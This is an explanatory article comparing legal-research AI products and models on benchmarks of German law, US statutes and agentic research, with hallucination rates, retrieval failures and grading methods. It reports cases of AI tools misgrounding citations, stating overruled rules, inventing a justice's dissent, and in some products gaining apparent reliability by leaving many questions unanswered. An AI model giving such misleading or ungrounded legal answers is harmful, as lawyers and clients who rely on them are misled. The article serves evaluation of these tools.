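*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests both problems with 312 questions on German law. To draft questions, Gemini 3 Pro compared successive versions of a provision, looked for a substantive change and wrote a case whose answer was meant to depend on it. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 questions and rejected more than half, often because the change was only editorial or both versions led to the same result.

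Of the accepted questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after the cutoff of November 1, 2024. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the termination of a lease. Such an objection needed a handwritten signature until January 1, 2025, when an email became enough. The researchers put these questions to two models whose training data ended before the cutoff. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

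The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks for the outcome, the legal reasoning and the version of the law:

| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome / reasoning / version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome / reasoning / version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40 / 0 / 14 | 24 / 0 / 5 |
| Web search | 47 / 3 / 17 | 63 / 17 / 56 |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83 / 50 / 75 | 87 / 51 / 70 |

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases but never with fully correct reasoning. Its reasoning earned partial credit, averaging about 0.2 out of 1. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so a model can reach the right outcome by luck. A model that perfectly remembered and applied the old rule would get most of the questions wrong, because the researchers chose cases in which the amendment changes the answer.

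ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude declined 22 times. The instruction in the prompt to rely only on the legal texts provided may have confused both models, because this condition included none.

To supply the right text, the researchers' software took the date from the question, removed every version of the law that wasn't valid on that date, and searched the remaining provisions for the most relevant ones. Having the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents worked about equally well. Both methods roughly doubled ChatGPT-5.1's correct outcomes and more than tripled Claude's. Even with the right text, half of the answers did not get full marks for reasoning.

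Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT-5.1. Both models could choose whether to search, and a model that doesn't identify a possible amendment may not search for one.

The other 197 questions need an older version of the law. In one, an auditor's careless work in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law limited the auditor's liability to €1 million. The limit is now €1.5 million. On the questions that involve a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 got 35% of outcomes right from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with statutes filtered by date. ChatGPT-5.2 got about half right from memory, slightly fewer with web search and 73% with the filtered statutes. With web search, models did markedly worse on events before late October 2014 than on later ones, probably because searches tend to return the current text.

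Filtering by date requires an archive of every past version, which can be hard to build. The French tax code alone has 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles, according to *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026). Germany has no official archive that software can read, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. Models can't yet reliably reconstruct missing versions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models produced the exact amended text of a statute only 50% of the time after one amendment and 21% after a series of them.

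A date filter works best when a question has one obvious date. If someone signed a guarantee in 2016 and a court ruled on it in 2023, the software still has to identify which date determines the governing law and whether an exception applies.

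## Search products and the effect of supplying statutes

To find the law, software has to filter provisions by date and also pick out the relevant ones from a collection that may hold more than 100,000. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell products that search their databases and use a language model to write an answer from the results.

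### How legal search works and fails

The two companies publish few details of their methods. Zubaer and colleagues describe the whole process for GPBam, their benchmark of German exam cases. They searched 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law in these steps:

1. Software splits the statutes into passages and labels each one with the name of the statute and the section number.
2. A small model turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
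3. Another model rewrites the case as three to five short legal questions. Searching with these questions found about three times as many of the relevant provisions as searching with the case itself.
4. For each question, the software ranks the passages twice, once by how close their embeddings are and once by how many words they share with the question.
5. It combines the rankings and gives the top ten passages to the model that writes the answer.

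To combine two rankings, the software gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each ranking and adds the scores. A passage that comes first by meaning and 30th by shared words scores 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.0275. One that comes fifth in both scores 2/65, or 0.0308, so it ranks higher.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is legally relevant, so a search can easily return text that only sounds right. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who made a mistake of fact while doing something immoral, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real order in a case brought by William Luther. The order is only about 900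 words long and uses the word "judge" nine times, which probably made it look similar to the question.

A search can also find a rule and miss the text that limits it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether Utah lets people keep benefits that the state overpaid by its own mistake. One subsection requires people to repay the money regardless of fault. A later subsection prevents the state from recovering its legal costs in that situation, and someone who read only that one might think the debt was gone. With court decisions, the limit may be in a different document. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current rule on abortion restrictions and cited a real case that no court had overturned. That case described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

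Finally, a model may find the right passage but misread it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a decision about the online game Second Life and claimed that the court had recognised players' rights in what they created, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, found a similar error with statutes. Colorado and federal law both count someone as an employer once they have employed a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. Google's Gemini correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but the federal one as 20 weeks.

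### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations when it launched Lexis+ AI, and a Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions based on how the products performed.

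Eighty of the questions were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice books. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, for example because courts disagreed or had overruled a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

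People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. They first checked whether an answer was correct, then whether its citations supported it. Suppose the question is whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate.
- "Yes", with no citation, is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.
- "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is "misgrounded".
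- "No" is incorrect.

Magesh and colleagues define a *hallucination* as an answer that is either incorrect or misgrounded. This definition covers every factual error and unsupported citation, not only fabricated authorities. A grader who had not seen the first grades marked 48 answers again and agreed on 85% of them.

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the others and leave out incomplete answers.

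| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. But when the two Thomson Reuters products gave a complete answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so much of their advantage came from leaving questions unanswered. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

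Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers at the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length could explain somewhat less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

The two products also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. The researchers assigned these causes by informed judgment, because they could see which documents a product had retrieved but not which excerpts the model had received.

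Westlaw's tool also often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw's citator had flagged. If so, a feature meant to prevent citations to bad law removed the reference that would have helped readers discover that the case had been overruled.

The products did best on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, for example, identified that one question relied on a time limit that Congress had since clarified, and cited the updated statute. A model that only imitated legal answers would probably have accepted the premise. However, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes a preliminary test in which Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell* and attributed this to her views on international copyright. She had joined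 the majority, and the case did not involve copyright.

### The companies' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's main research tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported that Thomson Reuters objected to using that product to research cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about the product the researchers hadn't tested. Both criticisms were fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

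Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study had included types of question that its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that its own data indicated a much lower hallucination rate. LexisNexis' *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters product* says that the company's promise was "not perfection" but that every linked citation would lead to a real document. This promise covers fabricated authorities, so a link to a real but irrelevant case would satisfy it.

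Both sides could be right about the questions they used. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones and don't present their rates as estimates of how often lawyers get wrong answers in daily use. Their results do refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. The companies' figures are harder to assess because the companies have not published the data, according to a commentary quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

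The rates are now mostly of historical interest because both companies have since released newer products. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test and its Protégé assistant in January 2025. Westlaw released CoCounsel in August 2025, though a federal appeals court has since found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff prepared with CoCounsel.

### Unemployment law in fifty states

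Afane and colleagues tested newer features of both products on *statutory surveys*, which compare the law of many states on one point. Westlaw advertises that its survey tool can save "hours or even days", and LexisNexis advertises that Protégé can do the work in minutes. Because surveys are a different task from answering research questions, the results can't show how much the products have improved since 2024.

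The test used LaborBench, which Hariri and Ho had built from official tables on unemployment insurance. This programme pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, under rules that vary by state. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling the tables, which fill 200 pages. A typical question is whether people in a given state can have income tax withheld from their benefits.

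Hariri and Ho first tried five models from 2024 with an ordinary search of state laws. Retrieval raised F1 by 18 points, but the best model still reached only 67%. Afane and colleagues then gave 1,647 yes-or-no questions to the survey tools and to STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, a system that academic researchers designed for statutes. These are the results in percent, measured against the Department's tables:

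| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval (best earlier model) | 66 | 57 | 81 | 67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 | 64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 | 41 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 | 81 |

Westlaw AI found nearly all the laws in question, but half of the laws it reported did not exist. Lexis+ AI was more often right when it reported a law, but it missed 71% of the laws that existed.

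One question shows the pattern clearly. People usually qualify for benefits through their wages in a fixed period, and some states offer an alternative period to those who earned too little in it. The Department listed 38 such states, and the researchers found that it should have included Missouri as well. Measured against those 39 states:

| System | States listed | Correct | Precision | Recall |
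|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 49 | 38 | 78% | 97% |
| Lexis+ AI | 19 | 16 | 84% | 41% |
| STARA | 37 | 36 | 97% | 92% |

A lawyer using Westlaw's list would have had to check 49 states to remove 11. A lawyer using the Lexis list would have had to search the 31 states it left out to find the 23 that belonged on it, which is harder because the list gives no citations to check for those states.

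Westlaw AI often seemed to treat a law on a related subject as if it answered the question. Asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food assistance from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited four provisions. One covers child support, another covers arrangements between states, and the other two cover recovering each kind of overpayment within its own programme. The answer cited real sources and explained each one, as a careful legal analysis would, but none of them authorises the deduction. The imitation hypothesis would predict this kind of error, even though the product had access to the law.

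Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states the user selected. When the researchers repeated 24 questions, selecting three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The tool's low recall may come partly from the way it handles large surveys. Lawyers who need only a few states might get better results, although 24 questions are too few to be sure.

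The accuracy figures overstate how well the products perform. The table implies that the correct answer to about 58% of the questions was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have matched Westlaw AI's accuracy and come within six points of Lexis+ AI's.

### How STARA keeps a provision in context

Statutes are hard to search partly because a single provision may make no sense alone. Suppose section 12(b)(3) contains only the words "work on a small farm". The words "Employment does not include" are at the start of section 12(b), and section 2 defines "small farm". A search that returns only section 12(b)(3) gives the model neither the words that make it an exclusion nor the definition of "small farm".

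STARA deals with this before it answers any questions. It splits a state's code into provisions and records where each one belongs in the hierarchy. To each provision, it then attaches the provisions above it, the definitions of its terms and the text of any provisions it refers to. In the example, the model would receive the exclusion, the definition and the line about farms together.

Ordinary retrieval gives the model a fixed number of top-ranked passages, so a provision ranked just below the cutoff has no effect on the answer. STARA instead uses keywords to discard provisions on other subjects, then has a language model judge each remaining provision. This takes much longer, about 3.3 hours for a question about all fifty states, or 50 minutes if STARA works on four states at once.

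STARA's keyword filter is a weak point, since a state may use unusual wording for a common rule. STARA missed 69 laws in the benchmark, and 24 of those came from two questions on which states' wording varies widely. It also searched only statutes, so it couldn't find rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or official guidance.

### Errors by the government's lawyers

STARA reported 181 laws that weren't in the Department's tables. The researchers checked them and concluded that 135 were real and that the government's lawyers had missed them. For example, the tables list financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep an overpayment. The statute also allows it when recovering the money would be unfair, or when an employer caused the overpayment by inducing or pressuring the worker. For Michigan, the tables were wrong on nine of 31 questions.

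Of the other 46 reports, two cited the law of the wrong state and 44 contained reasoning errors. Many of the reasoning errors involved rules that remain in the code but no longer apply to new claims. For example, STARA described a Michigan formula for calculating benefits that covers only claims from before October 2000. These errors are partly due to the prompt, which didn't specify whether such rules should count, but models also have trouble elsewhere identifying which version of a law applies.

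After these corrections, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%, its precision from 76% to 94% and its recall from 87% to 89%. There are several reasons to treat the higher figures with some caution:

- Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, also helped develop STARA. He is a co-author of LaborBench and of the 2024 test as well, so much of the independent evidence about these products comes from one group of researchers.
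- The researchers checked the cases in which STARA and the Department disagreed. If both had missed a law, nobody looked for it, and STARA kept its point.
- Some corrections depend on how one reads the question. The researchers counted Minnesota as having a self-employment programme because it runs one that does much the same thing under another name. The Department's lawyers may have used a narrower definition.
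- The researchers applied the corrections only to STARA's score, since Westlaw AI had 596 apparent false positives and checking them all would have taken too long. In a sample of 47, five turned out to be right.

Correcting the scores of the two commercial products would not change the ranking. The 135 laws make up about 8% of the benchmark, so even if Westlaw AI had found every one of them, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66%. Lexis+ AI had 97 apparent false positives, so its accuracy could have reached at most about 68%.

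The corrections affect one of Afane and colleagues' claims, that both products had a lower F1 than a program that always answers "yes". The figures for that program fit the corrected tables, in which about half the answers are "yes", but the products' scores use the original tables. Against the original tables, always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 59%, below Westlaw AI's 64%.

Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters of input, while Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000. For a question about farm workers, the other systems received over 1,500 characters of background on what counts as farm work and which differences between laws matter, while Westlaw AI received two sentences of instructions and a short summary of the federal rule. In another published example, the other systems had to find provisions on alcohol and drugs, but Westlaw AI's prompt was about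 misconduct at earlier jobs. This may be only a mistake in the appendix. The character limit makes the test a poor guide to the model behind the product, but customers have to work within the same limit.

All of these results also come from one area of law. STARA's advantage might be smaller in areas where the rules come mainly from court decisions, because it was not designed to read those.

### Supplying the statutes for a German exam

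On LaborBench, finding the right provision often settles the question. Writing a full legal opinion requires much more, and GPBam shows that the text of the statutes may then help little. After the 32 models had written their opinions from memory, Zubaer and colleagues gave seven of the models statutes, using eight versions of the search described above. They also tested an ideal version, called an *oracle*, which skips the search and supplies the full text of the provisions that the reference solution cites. It covered 91% of those provisions, and most of the rest were missing from the collection.

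| Model | From memory | Best of eight searches | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

The oracle added between two and six points out of 100. The searches added at most four, and that figure overstates the gain because picking the best of eight results for each model includes some luck. With the simplest search, Mistral Small's score fell by 2.5 points.

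The searches found few of the provisions that the solutions cite. A solution cites 52 provisions on average, so a search that returned ten passages could find at most 19% of them. Those searches found between 3.5% and 9.6%. The best search returned fifty passages and found 24%. It started from summaries of court decisions and looked up the statutes that those decisions had applied. But poor searching can't explain the small gain from the oracle, which involved no searching.

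Zubaer and colleagues also gave three models the names of the relevant provisions without their text. This changed the scores by less than one point, so the oracle's benefit came from the wording of the statutes, not from hints about which ones mattered. Even with the oracle, no model cited more than 41% of the solution's provisions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached that figure, compared with 26% from memory.

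One likely reason is that German lawyers rely on many concepts that courts and scholars have developed and that statutes rarely mention. One is the *Rücksichtnahmegebot*, which requires builders to show consideration for their neighbours. Such terms appear in 38.5% of the court decisions the researchers examined but in only 0.39% of the statute passages. Zubaer and colleagues mention an earlier study of German employment contracts in which summaries of how to assess a clause helped models more than the full legal sources did.

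This may be why supplying the right German statute helped much more with the questions about recent amendments, where the answer depended on a few changed words. Any one provision contributes much less to a 7,000-word opinion.

### Memory and good essays

Zubaer and colleagues also tested how well the 32 models could reproduce statutes from memory. They named a provision, such as section 154 of the code for the administrative courts, and asked for its exact text. A program scored how much of the official wording appeared in the same order. Half of the 200 provisions were those that the reference solutions cite most often, and the other half were those that appear in the most German court decisions.

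The best models can recite many statutory provisions from memory. Claude Opus 5 scored 90 out of 100 on the provisions that courts cite most, whereas GPT-3 never reproduced a section of the United States Code exactly. Models that recited provisions more accurately also tended to write better essays. The correlation between recitation and essay scores was 0.92 for the provisions in the solutions and 0.81 for those that courts cite.

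These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With 32 models, a correlation of 0.92 means a model's rank for essays was typically within about four places of its rank for recitation.

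The correlation can't establish that models write better opinions because they know the statutes. Training a larger model on more text usually improves both its memory and its reasoning. Essay scores also had a correlation of 0.85 with Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, which isn't a test of German law. When the researchers adjusted for this index, the correlation between essay scores and recitation fell to 0.75, which is still high, but a single index can't capture every difference between models. For example, a model trained on many German judgments and textbooks will have learned the important provisions, because they are quoted repeatedly, and also how lawyers argue about them. Its memory of the statutes would then be more a sign of that training than the cause of its good essays.

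The oracle is a more direct test because it changes only a model's access to the law. When it supplied the statutes, the two weakest models gained less than average, and the spread of scores grew slightly. If missing statutory text were the main obstacle, the weakest models should have gained the most and the scores should have moved closer together. Claude Opus 5 scored 33 points higher from memory than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, and the oracle raised DeepSeek's score by only four points.

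Memory may still matter, because a model that learned a statute in training may also have learned how it connects with other statutes, which a copy in the prompt can't supply. The seven models in the experiment also did not include the two that wrote best, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which might have made better use of the supplied statutes.

The marks are somewhat uncertain because the three models that graded the essays are only mid-sized and no human examiner has checked their work. Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 essays and put them in much the same order, but it gave the better ones lower marks, mainly because it was stricter about invented provisions and wrong conclusions. If the three graders were too lenient about invented provisions, the marks may understate the benefit of supplying the statutes, which should help models avoid such errors. Separately, the software chose all the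 passages before the model started writing, whereas the research agents in *Legal Research Bench* can search again if they find something missing.

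## Research agents and comparisons with lawyers

A research agent can read a case, find that a statute has since changed the rule, and look up the statute. *Legal Research Bench*, by Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI, tests how often such research produces an answer that a lawyer could rely on.

### The questions and the rubric

Fifteen practising American attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the 413 questions. Each question took them about four hours. The attorneys invented the facts so that models couldn't reproduce memorized answers, and they kept only questions on which attorneys could agree.

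In one published question, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A financing company buys the trailers and leases them to the haulage company for $2,200 a month each. Four months later both compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before it can fix them. The lease describes the payments as "absolute and unconditional". The haulage company wants to know whether it can stop paying and whether the financing company is responsible for the defects.

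The answer to both is no. Under Virginia's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, this arrangement is a "finance lease", in which the financing company essentially supplies only the money. Once a business accepts goods under such a lease, its promise to pay becomes irrevocable, and the usual implied warranties of quality don't bind the financing company. To answer correctly, an agent has to find the section on payment and check the definition of a finance lease in another section. One way to meet that definition is for the customer to receive a copy of the purchase contract before signing the lease, a detail that appears only briefly in the question.

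For each question, the attorneys listed the criteria that a correct answer must meet, with an average of 9.4 per question and 12 for the trailer question. Each criterion is worth one to three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central conclusion. Many of the others require a particular statute, case or interpretation. An answer must also pass a source check, which it fails if a link is invalid or leads to something other than the cited authority.

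Three models show how differently an agent can fail on the trailers:

- Claude Opus 4.8 used its tools 38 times and cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but it missed one criterion.
- Kimi K2.6 used its tools 174 times and met every criterion, but it cited no authority at all.
- Grok 4.3 never searched the database of court opinions. It cited three authorities and earned 76% of the points.

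### How reliable is the grader?

GPT-5.4 grades all the answers. To check its work, three attorneys independently graded 45 answers to 15 questions, which required 341 verdicts on individual criteria. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of these verdicts, and pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%.

These results suggest that GPT-5.4 grades about as well as a single attorney. It was compared with the majority view of three attorneys, which is a steadier standard than the view of one colleague. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, the three must have split two to one on about a quarter of the verdicts. The average attorney therefore agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, though partly because that attorney's own vote helped form it.

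GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on whether the whole answer was fully correct for 39 of the 45 answers. It was slightly too strict on individual criteria, so the published scores may be a little low. Even a perfect researcher would probably score below 100%. Drozdov and colleagues don't report how lawyers would do on the same questions, so the models' scores can't be compared with theirs.

### Scores with and without tools

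The paper covers thirteen models released between February and June 2026. These are the results for seven of them, in percent. "Partial credit" is the share of available points earned.

| Model | Fully correct: no tools | Fully correct: tools | Partial credit: no tools | Partial credit: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 83.4 |
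| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 38.5 | 58.0 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | 30.8 | 60.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 20.8 | 60.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 48.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2 | 12.6 | 42.6 | 68.0 |

Newer models do better. On the live leaderboard of Drozdov and colleagues, dated November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max share second place with 55.29%. The leaderboard uses only 208 of the 413 questions, which the company keeps private, so Gemini's lead is one question (116 correct answers against 115). The smaller set doesn't seem easier, because Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% on it, almost the same as in the paper.

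Newer or more expensive models aren't always better at legal research, though. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 50.48%, below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scores 28.85%, far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.08%. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 get the same score, but Muse Spark costs $0.59 per question and takes about five minutes, while Fable costs $23.06 and takes almost an hour.

The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. It lists GPT-6 Astra, at 39.42%, but not Astra for Law, which OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes as the same model with settings, tools and context for legal work. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) calls an updated version, released on November 17, a "top performer" on the benchmark.

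### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the points but gave fully correct answers to only 42.9% of the questions. If the model had an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each of 9.4 criteria, its chance of meeting all of them would be:

0.854^9.4 ≈ 0.23, or 23%

The real figure is almost twice as high. Part of the difference comes from averaging, because rubrics range from 1 to 31 criteria and short ones are much easier to pass. If half the questions had 5 criteria and half had 14, the model would pass 45% of the short ones and 11% of the long ones, for an average of 28%. In the real results across all thirteen models, 41.8% of answers were fully correct when the rubric had at most six criteria, and 15.2% when it had thirteen or more. The calculation is also only approximate because 85.4% is a share of points, not of criteria.

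The rest of the difference suggests that errors cluster. If they were independent, the failed answers would have earned about 81% of the points on average. They earned about 74%, based on the two published scores. The model got many questions entirely right and missed several things at once on others. One would expect this if some questions are harder, or if a wrong rule at the start spoils the later steps. The thirteen models also tended to fail on the same questions.

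When errors are clustered rather than scattered, a lawyer has fewer answers to correct, but the flawed ones need more than a small repair. Across all the models, about 41% of the failed answers missed a three-point criterion, often the central conclusion. It would help if agents could indicate which answers were doubtful, but Drozdov and colleagues leave that for future work.

Another 4.3% of all runs met every criterion but failed the source check. Since 27.2% of runs passed completely, about one in seven answers with the right legal content had a problem with its sources. Such a problem doesn't necessarily mean fabrication. A real case with a mistyped web address would fail, as did Kimi K2.6's answer about the trailers, which had no sources to check. But a lawyer would still have to find the authority again before citing it.

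### Areas of law and conflicting authorities

The leaderboard shows large differences between areas of law. The averages here cover 91 models, and a question can belong to more than one area.

| Area | Questions | Average, % | Best model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8 | 80.0 |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9 | 69.7 |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1 | 63.0 |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
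| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
| Criminal | 57 | 27.8 | 59.6 |
| Immigration | 11 | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Family | 22 | 15.9 | 45.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave fully correct answers to 24 of the 30 health questions but only 3 of the 22 family questions. Good results on health law could therefore badly mislead a user about how it would handle a custody dispute. The published results don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that family law depends heavily on state law and on how courts have used their discretion, while agencies publish health regulations in an easily searchable form. Questions about regulations were also the easiest type in the paper, with 31.0% answered fully correctly, compared with 23.3% for questions about applying precedents to facts.

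Agents have particular trouble reconciling authorities. The paper has 116 questions that require an agent to combine several authorities, for example by comparing states, resolving conflicting precedents or working out how two sets of rules interact. The models answered 20.4% of these fully correctly, compared with 29.9% of the other questions, and every model did worse on them. These questions have slightly fewer rubric criteria than the rest, so longer rubrics don't explain the gap. After adjusting for the number of criteria, the number of sources and the area of law, the odds of a fully correct answer were still about a third lower. An agent that has found one clear authority may have little reason to keep looking for another that contradicts it.

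The models had less difficulty with rules that may have changed, getting 28.7% of those 66 questions fully right, close to their overall average. In TALD-Bench, by contrast, models without search usually applied current law to old events. The two results are probably compatible, because *Legal Research Bench* gives an "as of" date when the law may change, and its agents can check whether a rule still stands. Many of these questions also ask whether a precedent is still valid or how a doctrine developed, so preferring the newest law would do less harm than it does when an old statute governs.

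### Why tools helped so much

All thirteen models did better with tools than any of them did without. Without tools, they lost an average of 22.5 percentage points. Drozdov and colleagues point out that the strongest models lost the most, but these models also had the highest scores with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 80% of its fully correct answers, and GPT-5.4-mini lost 83%.

In GPBam, the German exam benchmark, supplying the relevant statutes raised scores by only two to six points out of 100. The gains from tools look larger partly because of all-pass scoring, which turns a moderate gain on each criterion into a large gain in fully correct answers. Partial credit is a fairer comparison, but even by that measure the tools added 22 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and almost 26 on average. Stronger models cannot explain the difference either, because GPT-5.4-mini gained 25 points.

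A more likely explanation is that the tools supply more than statutes. GPBam's models received the text of the provisions but not the court decisions and scholarship that contain much of German legal doctrine. An American agent can open court opinions, which often state the governing test and apply it to similar facts. The grading also matters, because criteria in *Legal Research Bench* often require a particular authority, so finding it earns points more directly than in a long exam essay.

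The models without tools also had to answer in a single step, while the agents could work for up to three hours. Some of the agents' gain could come from the extra time. Testing models with the same time but no access to documents would separate the effect of time from the effect of document access.

Using the tools more often didn't help by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of the thirteen models, about 12 per question, and used its tools 29 times. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns and used its tools 112 times, mostly for web searches, but was fully correct on only 15.5% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 split its searches about equally between the web and court opinions, while the models as a group searched the web more than twice as often as opinions. After looking at how models handled the question about the trailers, Drozdov and colleagues concluded that stronger agents spend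 more effort reading and checking authorities instead of repeating searches.

These results favour the reference hypothesis, at least for the best agents. A model that only imitated the form of a legal answer would gain much less from access to the law. However, Claude Opus 4.8 could earn 63% of the points from memory alone, so a correct conclusion followed by a valid link doesn't prove that the model drew the conclusion from the linked document.

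### Work on supplied documents

Agents often leave something out even when they don't have to find the law. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published its *Legal Agent Benchmark* in May 2026, with more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 criteria. In one task, the agent reads the contracts of a company up for sale and reports which ones restrict a change of ownership.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 120 private tasks, with supplied files and no internet access. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but completing only 27.08% of the tasks. The public figures imply about 62 criteria per task. If the private tasks have as many, a model with the same score but independent errors would complete about 10% of them, so errors cluster in particular tasks here too.

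With this many criteria, one mistake in the rubric can make a task impossible to pass. Before this version of the test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If each came from a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass.

Most of the failures seem to be omissions. In a separate run by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria and completed 20.8% of the tasks, but had only about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks. That low rate is encouraging, although omitting a clause from a report may harm a client just as much as inventing a fact.

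### Lawyers against AI products in 2025

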